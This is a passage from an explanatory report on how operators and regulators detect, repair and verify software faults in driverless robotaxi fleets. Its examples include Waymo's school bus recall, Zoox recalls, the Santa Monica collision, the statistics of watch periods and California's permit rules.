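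Analysts often need to compare two software releases. Suppose, in another invented case, that the old release had 2 violations in 30,000 encounters and the new one had 8 in 20,000. The rates are 0.67 and 4 per 10,000, a sixfold difference. If the releases were equally good, each of the ten violations would have a 40% chance of falling under the new release, because it accounts for 40% of the encounters. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that eight or more do so:

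P(*X* ≥ 8) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(10−*k*) for *k* = 8 to 10 ≈ 0.012

C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the ten violations. A result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 80 comparisons. That is strong evidence if the analyst suspected the new release beforehand. An automated system that compares hundreds of situations every week will produce several such results by chance, so each one needs checking against new data.

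All these formulas assume independent events. The three taxis that drove into one closure near Burlingame in November 2026 ran the same software and encountered the same cones, so they were not three independent events. In a rate estimate they count as one event, and the exposure is the number of closures the fleet encountered.

Waymo had a similar pattern earlier that year. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company listed one entry into a Phoenix construction zone on 11 April, five on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. If these thirteen entries were independent, the top of the 95% interval for the event rate would be about three times the bottom, but counting each date as one event leaves three events and raises that ratio to about fourteen.

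A cluster of similar failures is good evidence that they share a cause, but weak evidence of how often the failure occurs. When seven cars make the same mistake on the same day, unrelated lighting or traffic conditions are unlikely to explain it.

### Replaying the events and finding the cause

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data back through the same software version and check whether the wrong decision recurs. They can then run the scene through the previous release. If the older software keeps the car stopped where the newer software drives on, a change between the two versions probably caused the failure.

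Replaying a recorded drive stops being realistic once the software acts differently than it did on the road, because the recorded traffic still reacts to what the car did that day. Engineers then need a simulation in which other road users respond to the car, and its results are only as reliable as those simulated responses. Changing one detail at a time, such as the distance to the bus or the position of a car behind, shows how wide a range of conditions produces the failure. In the school bus investigation, NHTSA requested the results of any simulations, and video of each incident alongside the path the ADS had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users.

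One event may be enough to reveal a systematic failure if engineers can identify the cause in the code. In Pony.ai's 2021 crash, a rounding difference led the automated driving system to shut down. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so in the usual format 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and a test for exact equality with 0.3 fails. Two calculations of a car's position can differ in the same harmless way, and Pony.ai's diagnostic check treated such a difference as a location error. After the shutdown, the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median, and nobody was hurt, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022).

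Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated every affected system the next day. Its release records showed that the fault had been present since July. A second crash might have taken years to occur, because there were only three cars and the company called the combination of circumstances "very rare", and it would have taught the engineers nothing new. NHTSA told Pony.ai in February 2022 that it considered the fault a safety defect, and the resulting recall was the agency's first for an automated driving system, as Metro reported.

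A false alarm should be harmless if the car responds by stopping safely, but this car's driving system shut down mid-manoeuvre and the car kept rolling. The rounding error does not explain that response. The remedy in the filing corrects the check, but a genuine location error at the same spot might still have caused the car to hit the street sign. A thorough analysis would therefore treat the shutdown response as a second possible fault.

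### Searching old recordings for missed cases

Once engineers know the cause, they can search stored data for matching events, such as every time a car moved off near a bus with its stop arm out. This can reveal earlier events that nobody had recognised as part of a pattern. In Waymo's first known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Field monitoring picked up the event, but Waymo only later recognised it as the first in the series.

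Such a search misses cases in which the ADS never identified the bus, because the recording has no label to search for. Outside records can reveal some of these cases. After the Atlanta incident, Austin's school district reviewed footage from its own buses and found 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars since classes began in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any of them. Analysts should check the dates of such passes against the suspected release, because a pass that occurred before a car received the August software needs a different explanation.

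Comparing two separate searches also gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. Suppose the operator finds 15 cases and the school district finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The operator found 6 of the district's 10, so it probably finds about 60% of all cases, which puts the total at about 15/0.6 = 25. The two searches found 19 different cases, so about six remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to find the obvious cases, such as those in broad daylight, the true total is higher than the estimate.

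### Safety performance indicators

The analysis so far has started with an event, whereas a *safety performance indicator* starts with a claim in the safety case. The indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and crossing that threshold would show that the claim is failing on the road. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe such indicators as a way to check whether the assumptions behind the safety case hold.

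Some quantities are hard to measure directly. Schubert and colleagues give the example of a car that must detect pedestrians at a crossing. The car can't count the ones it misses, so engineers may instead monitor the perception model's uncertainty, along with weather, speed and time of day. These substitutes give early warning, but a model can be confident and wrong, so an operator also needs indicators based on actual failures.

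The following invented indicator does that for school buses. It assumes that the fleet has about 3,000 relevant encounters a week.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cars illegally pass a stopped school bus no more than once in 10,000 encounters |
| Event counted | A car passes the bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out, whatever the ADS detected and whoever approved the move |
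| Exposure | Encounters with a stopped bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out |
| Sources | Vehicle recordings, citations, complaints and footage from school buses |
| Period | Four weeks, or about 12,000 encounters |
| Threshold | Four events |
| Response | A named safety officer decides within 24 hours whether to keep the cars away from school buses while engineers investigate |

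If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, the operator should expect 1.2 events in four weeks, and the chance of four or more is about 3%. If the rate is five times as high, that chance rises to about 85%. A threshold of two would detect the higher rate sooner, but it would raise a false alarm in about a third of four-week periods when the true rate is one in 10,000. The operator should write down its choice of threshold before it has any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to raise the threshold after a bad month.

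A breach gives the operator reason to doubt the claim but does not prove it false. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of counterargument a *defeater*, which the developer must either answer or openly accept as a remaining risk. The operator could answer it by showing that the count was wrong or by fixing the fault. It could also narrow the claim, for example by removing stopped school buses from the operational design domain (ODD), as Koopman urged Waymo to do. Until the operator does one of these, any other claim that relied on correct behaviour around buses is also in doubt.

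### Comparing the fleet with human drivers

Waymo often answers criticism of a specific failure by citing its overall crash record, which is good. The main peer-reviewed comparison comes from the company's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles with no human driver. It sorted crashes into eleven groups and compared the rates with human benchmarks built from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. According to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries were also significantly less frequent. An earlier study by the group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

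Waymo reports that through December 2025 its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 544 fewer. These figures imply a benchmark of about 663 crashes for human drivers, compared with about 119 for Waymo. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Waymo reports a 92% reduction, or 35 fewer, which implies that its cars had about three. Even allowing for the uncertainty in a count of three, the reduction would be at least about 75% if the benchmark is right.

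These studies are most open to criticism for their benchmarks. Human drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, while driverless operators must report many minor ones, so researchers have to correct for the difference. When Waymo writes the study, a company with an interest in the result chooses the corrections.

Independent data also show an advantage, although its size varies. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes (Streetsblog USA, 2026). The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, where inconsistent police reporting may have distorted the result. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that one analysis of claims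 over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer for bodily injury and 88% fewer for property damage.

Beyond the benchmarks, Koopman's more fundamental criticism is that Waymo drove most of its miles with earlier software, so a strong historical record does not establish that the current release is safe. The school bus fault supports this criticism, because Waymo itself says the behaviour first appeared with a particular release.

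The school bus fault would hardly have shown up in Waymo's overall numbers. None of the passes led to a collision, so they added nothing to the crash rate. Even if ten of them had injured a child, Waymo's count would have risen from about 119 to 129, and the reported reduction would have fallen from 82% to a little over 80%. Stopped school buses make up a tiny part of a taxi's day, so they have little effect on the average.

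The fleet's average safety record still matters for some decisions. If people would otherwise travel with human drivers who crash more often, withdrawing the whole fleet could cause more injuries than it prevents. That is a reasonable argument against shutting down the service, but it doesn't excuse a known fault that the operator could repair or avoid. Koopman proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. This is the better test for a systematic failure because under it a good record at intersections can't make up for a bad one around school buses.

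### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Most of the facts are clear, but people disagree about whether the event reveals any fault.

The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), it was travelling at 17 mph when the girl got out of the last of five cars queued in the opposite direction and ran across the road through the gap in front of that car. The automated car braked but hit her near its right headlight. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

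Waymo presents the event as a success. According to CBT News, the company said that the ADS detected the girl immediately and braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. Waymo used a computer model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. It describes the model as peer-reviewed, but peer review of a model does not cover the inputs chosen for one crash. Waymo also appears to assume that the human driver would have approached at the same speed, though a careful person might have been driving more slowly.

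NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school used "appropriate caution", given that it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding the 15 mph limit moments earlier. This is plausible, since a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds, but the car could also have sped up after leaving the 15 mph zone.

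A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed could matter. Under constant braking *a* over a distance *d*, the speed falls from *v*₀ to *v*₁ according to

*v*₀² − *v*₁² = 2*ad*

Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 289 − 36 = 253. At 15 mph the square is only 225, so the same braking from the same point would have stopped the car just before it reached the girl. This calculation is not conclusive, because the published speeds are rounded and at a different speed the car and the girl would have met differently or not at all. But it suggests that the decision about speed deserves as much scrutiny as the car's reaction.

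One collision gives almost no information about a rate, and waiting for more collisions would be indefensible. The operator can instead examine the thousands of times its cars passed a school without incident. For each pass, engineers can place a simulated child in the gaps between stopped vehicles and calculate whether the car could have stopped in time. If the cars regularly drive too fast to stop at drop-off time, the fleet has a systematic failure, even though only one child has been hit. If they usually slow down, engineers should look for what was different on the morning of the collision.

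## Repairing the whole fleet and checking that the repair worked

Once engineers have confirmed a fault, the operator has to protect people from it, change the software, test the change, install it in every car, notify the regulator and watch for a recurrence. Zoox did most of this in just over three weeks in April 2025. On 8 April, one of its empty robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox describes the cause in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). When another car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could predict with too much confidence that the car would keep going, and would plan the robotaxi's path based on that prediction.

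Zoox stopped all its driverless cars that day. By 10 April its simulations showed that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, so it restarted service in areas where the cars never drive that fast and kept them off the faster Las Vegas routes. Engineers confirmed the cause on 11 April and tested a fix in simulation and in cars with a human driver. The fix passed an internal safety review on 15 April and reached every car by 17 April, when full service resumed. Zoox filed the recall on 1 May.

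The faulty software had been on the road since August 2024, and Zoox describes one collision in that time. A few days without another collision would have been likely even without the repair, so the evidence for letting the vehicles back onto fast roads came from simulation and test driving.

### Interim measures

Before new software is ready, an operator can make a fault less dangerous by stopping the fleet, as Zoox did, or by keeping the cars away from the conditions in which the fault appears.

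On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its automated driving system detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted all 3,791 of its driverless cars the same day, using weather rules and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher.

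Waymo could act this quickly because it did not change the driving software. As a result, a car might still slow down and drive into deep water in a place that neither the map nor the weather rules covered. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the recall. In its reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

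Waymo may have had an earlier warning. Traffic Technology Today reported that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April, an incident missing from the filing's chronology. The recall concerns only higher-speed roads, so that car may have had a different problem. But if Waymo had restricted its cars after that incident, it would have gained sixteen days.

Zoox was slower to add a restriction in June 2026, after a robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene that had no cones around it. The car braked hard, stopped and reversed under a remote employee's guidance. Zoox already had measures to keep its cars away from active fires, but it strengthened them only after its safety committee decided on a recall on 7 July, 17 days after the event, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). A company can route cars around fires before it settles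 whether an event reveals a legal defect. It can start with a broad restriction and narrow it as engineers learn more, as Zoox had done in Las Vegas.

### Changing, testing and releasing the software

A failure can have several causes, and an update that removes one leaves the others in place. In 2025 Zoox counted 62 times that its cars had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections. Zoox gives three causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025): the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, the route changed unexpectedly, or the car made a poor attempt to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update on 7 November dealt with only some of the crossings. Zoox kept counting, and on 19 December it sent out a second update to address further causes.

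Engineers first replay the known failures, and variations on them, with the new software. They also need *regression tests*, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. For example, if they fixed the school bus fault simply by making the cars more reluctant to move, a car could stay stopped in front of an ambulance. The tests therefore have to include ambulances, ordinary city buses, and school buses that have switched off their lights and are waiting to pull out.

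Tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, so operators usually send an update to a few cars first, compare their behaviour with that of the rest of the fleet, and then widen the release. This is called a *staged release*. If a serious new problem appears, the operator can return those few cars to the old version.

A small first stage reliably detects only frequent errors. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and 5% of its cars receive the update. Those cars drive about 100,000 miles in the first week. If the update causes a new error every 20,000 miles, the operator should expect about five cases that week and will almost certainly see at least one. If the error occurs once in a million miles, the chance of seeing it that week is only about 10%.

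A cautious rollout also leaves waiting cars with the old fault for longer. An operator can release an urgent repair faster if the new version changes nothing else. Bundling the repair with other changes adds testing and makes it harder to tell which change caused any new problem.

### What a recall means when the operator owns every car

For a private car, a recall means a letter to the owner and a free repair, usually at a dealer's workshop. Waymo and Zoox own all their robotaxis, so they have no outside owners to notify and can install a remedy before they file anything. The word "recall" still misleads people. Waymo kept its robotaxis running during the school bus recall, as it told ABC7 News in *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas*, but Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) stated that the recall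 had removed 3,067 of them from the road.

A company must file within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, but that determination can come long after the repair. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers, although in November 2024 it had already released the software that it said resolved the problem.

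Until the company files, outsiders do not know that there was a repair to check. The filing records the defect, the software that had it, what the remedy changes and when the last car received it. NHTSA can then compare later incidents with that date. A late filing may do little harm if the repair works, but it delays this check.

The agency also requires eight quarterly reports and three annual ones after a recall. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy, which is useful when thousands of private owners may ignore a recall letter. A robotaxi company can update its whole fleet before it files a report. Zoox called its April 2025 recall complete because every car on public roads had the new software, but that does not show that the software fixed the fault.

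The table gives the dates for six recalls. The interval runs from the first event in the company's account to the day the last car received the software.

| Fault | First known event | Last car updated | Interval | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox: car creeping out of a driveway | 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 9 days | 1 May 2025 |
| Zoox: unnecessary lane crossings | 26 August 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 115 days | 22 December 2025 |
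| Waymo: stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 days | 10 December 2025 |
| Waymo: flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Remedy in development in May 2026 | None; restricted the same day | 1 May 2026 |
| Waymo: manual traffic control | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 days | 19 November 2026 |
| Zoox: heavy smoke | 20 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 25 days | By 16 July 2026 |

The recall on manual traffic control took the longest. It followed the crash of a car that had lost sight of an officer directing traffic. Avoiding such a crash requires new driving behaviour, because the ADS has to retain an instruction after it can no longer detect the person who gave it, and determine when the instruction has expired. Map and weather limits like those Waymo used for floods would help little, because an officer can start directing traffic at any junction where the signals fail.

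The software was already in every car when Waymo filed that recall. On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, for closed freeway lanes, while the remedy was still unfinished, The Straits Times reported. Readers can't tell from the word "recall" alone whether cars on the road still have the fault.

### The school bus recall

In the school bus case, Waymo found a clear cause, updated the software quickly and completed a recall, but its cars continued to pass buses afterwards. By October 2025 its engineers had traced the early starts to the release of 20 August. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a *hotfix*, an update outside the normal release schedule, and began to analyse how dangerous the behaviour was. According to the filing NHTSA published, the hotfix reached the fleet in steps between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, the ADS no longer ranked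 getting out of a bus's way above staying stopped for its red lights or stop arm.

Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. In a letter of 20 November, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates (Carrier Management, 2025).

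Those five passes don't prove that the hotfix failed, because the staged release was still under way for much of November and some of the cars may have been running the old software. Settling the question requires knowing which version each car had installed at the time. An operator that tells a school district "we have updated the software" should also say how many cars still lack the update.

NHTSA followed up on the letter on 24 November. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of its defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours, had a fix, and would file a recall (Topka, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after a review that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The next day, NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions and warned that failing to answer could bring fines of up to $27,874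 per violation per day. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, 23 days after it had finished updating them.

By then the Austin district had recorded another violation, in early December. Two more followed on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB. By late January the district had counted 23 violations. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, Education Week reported, and was still working to determine the probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March.

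The hotfix may still have worked as its engineers intended, because changing the car's priorities could not correct a remote agent's wrong answer like the one on 12 January. Some of the cars that passed stopped school buses in Atlanta may have done so for yet another reason. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counted six such passes there since May 2025, and any before 20 August predate the release that Waymo blamed.

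#### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* into Waymo's vehicles. In a recall query, the agency investigates whether a recall covered the right vehicles and fixed the defect. This one covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It closed its original investigation the same week, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. NHTSA also opens recall queries for conventional cars. Two weeks before the Waymo query, it opened one into a Ford recall after five complaints that repaired rear-view cameras still froze.

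NHTSA based the query on its finding that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. Austin and Atlanta together had reported 25 by 20 November. If the agency's total includes those, it must know of roughly another 25 from after the repair, far more than the few that Austin had added by late January.

The failure rate may have fallen even though most of the incidents happened after the repair. The agency looked at nearly a year of driving after the repair, compared with about three months between the August release and the repair's completion. The fleet also grew, and publicity may have led more people to report incidents. But a successful repair should have reduced the number of incidents to nearly zero.

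Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. That could be true even if the recall remedy failed, because later releases may have fixed what the hotfix missed. The two statements together make the hotfix look worse, because if the incidents ended when the citations did, most of them happened in the four and a half months after the repair. The number per week could then hardly have dropped by much more than half.

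The absence of citations is still some evidence that violations are rare. About 31 weeks passed between the end of March and NHTSA's announcement, of which roughly 20 were school weeks. An assumed 3,000 relevant encounters a week would make 60,000 encounters. If every violation led to a citation, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the violation rate at one in 20,000. But a citation usually requires a camera on the bus or an officer nearby. If only one in ten violations led to a citation, the limit would be one in 2,000. Waymo could make its statement far more convincing by publishing its encounters and all detected passes, cited or not.

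Waymo also told reporters that it favours further discussion of recall procedures for software that companies keep updating. The difficulty is real, since newer versions have replaced the November 2025 software. But the filing gave a fixed date and described the remedy, which allowed NHTSA to notice that most incidents came after that date. If companies could replace a declared remedy with continuous improvements, it would be harder to establish that any particular repair had failed.

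### How long to watch

After a repair, the operator has to count clean miles, and the number it needs is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a fault used to occur once every 10 million miles. Under the Poisson model from the previous section, the chance of driving *M* million miles without seeing it, if the repair did nothing at all, is

P(0) = e^(−*M*/10)

For 6 million miles this is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. At 2 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's distance when NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation, a fleet covers those miles in three weeks. A useless repair would therefore look successful at that point more often than not.

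To have 95% confidence that the rate has fallen, the operator needs enough clean miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

*M* = −10 ln(0.05) ≈ 30

The fleet must drive about 30 million miles without a recurrence, which takes 15 weeks at about 2 million miles a week. At Waymo's more recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, it would take about eight weeks.

| Clean miles | Weeks at 2 million a week | Chance if the repair did nothing | Chance if the repair halved the rate |
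|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 3 | 55% | 74% |
| 10 million | 5 | 37% | 61% |
| 20 million | 10 | 14% | 37% |
| 30 million | 15 | 5% | 22% |
| 60 million | 30 | 0.2% | 5% |

As the last column shows, a clean record is weak evidence of how much a repair reduced failures. If the repair removed only half of them, the fleet would still have about a one-in-five chance of driving 30 million miles without a failure. To show with the same confidence that the fault now occurs less than once in 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a failure, which would take nearly three years at 2 million miles a week.

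An operator that misses some recurrences must monitor the fleet for proportionally more miles. If it detects only a third of them, it needs 90 million miles instead of 30 million. The estimated failure rate before the repair may also be wrong, since it often comes from two or three events. If the actual rate was one failure in 20 million miles, 30 million miles without a failure would not be surprising even if the repair had never been made.

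If the fault recurs once during the watch, the operator needs about 47 million miles in total, or 24 weeks, instead of 30 million miles to reach the same confidence. The watch has to be longer because a run with at most one event is more likely to happen by luck than a run with none. The operator should have chosen this rule before the watch began. It also has to examine the recurrence, because even one event with the old cause shows that the repair is incomplete.

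For hazards that come and go, the operator should again count encounters rather than miles, since a fleet can drive 30 million miles in a dry summer without encountering a flooded road. Counting encounters can also shorten the monitoring period. If cars used to fail once in 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, 3,000 encounters without a failure are enough to check the repair, and a large fleet may have those in about a week.

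A 15-week monitoring period will probably span several software releases. The operator can combine the miles driven on each release only if it has reason to believe the newer versions handle the hazard the same way. As the school bus fault showed, a change to one part of the software can cause faults in another, so the original failures belong in the regression tests for every later release, even those that seem unrelated to buses.

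### Whether to keep driving near the hazard during the watch

While Waymo was checking that its school bus repair worked, school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked it to keep its cars away during school hours. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Austin wanted no Waymo cars between 5:20 and 9:30 in the morning or between 3 and 7 in the afternoon. Those periods add up to just over eight hours each school day and include both rush hours. Waymo refused, according to Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

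Waymo argued that its updated cars already performed better than human drivers around school buses. If so, a pause would move some riders into human-driven cars, which were more likely to pass a bus illegally. The argument has some force, since on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Waymo could also point out that no car had hit a child during any of these passes, and that the sensors still monitored for pedestrians while a car passed a bus.

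But the company announced the recall only 18 days after finishing the update, which left little time to prove the claim, and it published no count of encounters to support it. Austin then recorded another pass in early December. According to Wilkins's *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, the district's police chief told CNN that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating". The operator, which earned money from the rides, decided whether the evidence was good enough, while the families bore the risk of a failed repair.

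During a complete pause, cars would not meet school buses and so would produce no evidence about how they behave around them, a problem the district's request did not address. When the pause ended, the operator would know little more about how the repair worked on real roads than when it began. The freeway recall of summer 2026 shows that the risky moment is when service resumes. Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June, before every car had the new software, and its cars entered another closed construction zone that November.

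The operator can still collect the evidence without exposing children to unsupervised cars. It can send cars with safety drivers along school bus routes and stage encounters with a real bus on a closed course. Meanwhile, the driverless cars can avoid streets with scheduled bus stops when children use those stops, and keep serving the rest of the city. Waymo would have some detours and slower trips, but this would disrupt service far less than suspending it for eight hours a day. Zoox used the same approach when it kept its cars off the fast roads and let them run elsewhere.

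In December 2025 there was no good evidence that the repair worked, and Waymo could have restricted service without stopping it entirely. It should have done so until the watch period was over. Its refusal would have been reasonable if the evidence had been good and the district had offered only a choice between full service and none. A fault that can kill a child also justifies a stricter standard than one that leaves a car stopped across a driveway, even if both occur equally often.

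### When to close a fault

Regulators have no fixed formula for this. NHTSA ended its 14-month investigation of Waymo's "unexpected" driving in 2025 after considering two recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*. An operator can be more specific. It should close a fault only when all of these conditions hold:

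1. **Every known event has an explanation.** Engineers can reproduce the failure in the old software, and they have assigned each event to a cause. If some events do not fit, they stay open as a separate fault.
2. **The new software passes the right tests.** It handles the original events and variations on them, and it has not damaged related behaviour, such as making way for ambulances.
3. **Every car has the repair.** The records show the version in each vehicle, including those in storage, and no car can return to the faulty version by accident.
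4. **The watch was long enough.** The operator set the required number of miles or encounters beforehand, and allowed for the failures that it probably does not detect.
5. **Outside records agree.** Someone has checked citations, complaints and footage, such as recordings from school bus cameras, for cases that the fleet's own data missed.
6. **The fleet has met the hazard without its temporary limits.** The operator has lifted them in steps, first with safety drivers and then in a small part of the fleet.
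7. **Somebody independent has agreed.** The person who signs off did not write the repair and does not answer for the service's growth.

The school bus fault did not meet the first condition in early December 2026, because NHTSA was still looking for the causes of the later incidents. After closing a fault, the operator should also keep the original events in its regression tests and reopen the file if even one new failure of the same kind occurs.

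## Limiting where and when the vehicles may drive

Operators need a way to keep their cars off certain roads while they repair a fault, and regulators need a way to keep cars off roads they never approved. Four layers enforce these limits. The permit specifies the conditions in which a company may run driverless cars. The operator's map and trip routing keep the cars within those conditions, and each car checks whether it is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD). If the first three layers fail, the regulator can order a tighter limit. In 2026 those three layers repeatedly failed to keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes.

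A limit is enforceable only if somebody can check afterwards whether a car broke it. "No driving in heavy rain" is too vague, because two engineers can disagree about what is heavy. A usable limit specifies a quantity, a threshold, a source of measurement and a response. For example, a car might have to stay off roads with speed limits above 40 mph while the nearest weather station reports more than 10 mm of rain an hour, and leave at the next exit if it is already on one. Limits on place and time are easier to write, because the operator can check them with a map and a clock before the trip starts, while rain, smoke and roadworks can appear during it.

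### California's permit ladder

California requires a company to test with a driver, then without one, before it can offer a driverless service. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the deployment rules give the minimum test distances.

| Permission sought | Ordinary cars | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
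| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 driverless miles | 500,000 driverless miles |
| Extension of a deployed service | 25,000 test miles, with or without a driver | 250,000 test miles, with or without a driver |

The test miles must cover the whole intended ODD, but the rules set no minimum for any one type of road or hazard. A company that wants to add freeways could meet the requirement without encountering many lane closures. The totals can screen out a poor system, but they are too small to show that a system is safe. Waymo's fleet, which drives 50 million miles a quarter, covers 50,000 miles in a little over two hours. If a test fleet drives 50,000 miles without a certain kind of failure, the rule of three implies only that the failure probably occurs less than once in 17,000 miles.

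Most of the argument for safety therefore has to come from the safety case. The California DMV requires it to cover functional safety (protection against malfunctions), the safety of the intended function (protection against hazards that arise when nothing has broken), artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The department may consult outside experts when it reviews the case.

The company must also certify that its cars are designed to be "incapable" of driving themselves outside the ODD. Software can strictly enforce a city boundary or a closing time, but it can't guarantee that a car never drives in fog, which may form after the car sets out in clear weather. For such conditions, the company has to list what the car cannot handle, explain how it recognises bad weather, and describe how it responds, for instance by handing over to a remote driver or continuing to a place where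 it can stop safely. Someone at the company signs these documents under penalty of perjury. The company must also send local authorities a list of every public road the cars will use, with the days and hours, so a city at least has something it can check.

After deployment, the company needs fresh approval before it makes any of these changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
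- a new area
- different days or hours
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the one on the permit
- removal of a condition that the company had listed as off limits
- a new make or model of vehicle

The generous speed allowance would let a car approved for 50 mph go up to 65 mph on the same type of road without a new application, although its braking distance would grow by 69%. The company couldn't then use the allowance again to raise the speed further, because the limit applies to the total increase over the approved permit.

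New software is not on the list, so the permit limits where the cars drive but lets the company choose which version of the software they use. The Waymo release of August 2025 that led cars to pass stopped school buses would have needed no approval under these rules, because it didn't change where, when or how fast the cars could drive. Requiring approval for every release would be worse, since the DMV may take 30 business days just to decide whether an application is complete, and urgent repairs would have to wait too.

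Deployment permits do not expire, so if the DMV approves a type of road that the cars handle badly, the approval stands until incidents reveal the mistake. The DMV can act faster against a company that deploys automated functions it never disclosed, because it can suspend that company's permit immediately.

### The operator's map and trip routing

The operator has to turn the permit into data that the cars can use. Routing software treats the road network as a set of short segments, each with a speed limit, a road type and other attributes. To impose a limit, the operator marks segments as unavailable, permanently or for certain hours, and the software plans trips that avoid them. The software also has to check these limits before it accepts a ride. If a zone closes at 11 pm, the system should turn down a twenty-minute trip that would start there at 10:50.

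A company can change where and when its whole fleet may drive within hours, as Waymo showed after the San Antonio flood. These limits are dependable for anything the map contains, but they fail when the map is wrong. California makes companies certify that they continually update their maps to match the physical road, but the rules set no deadline for updates. Road agencies publish planned closures, but crews start late, move their cones, or close lanes unexpectedly after crashes.

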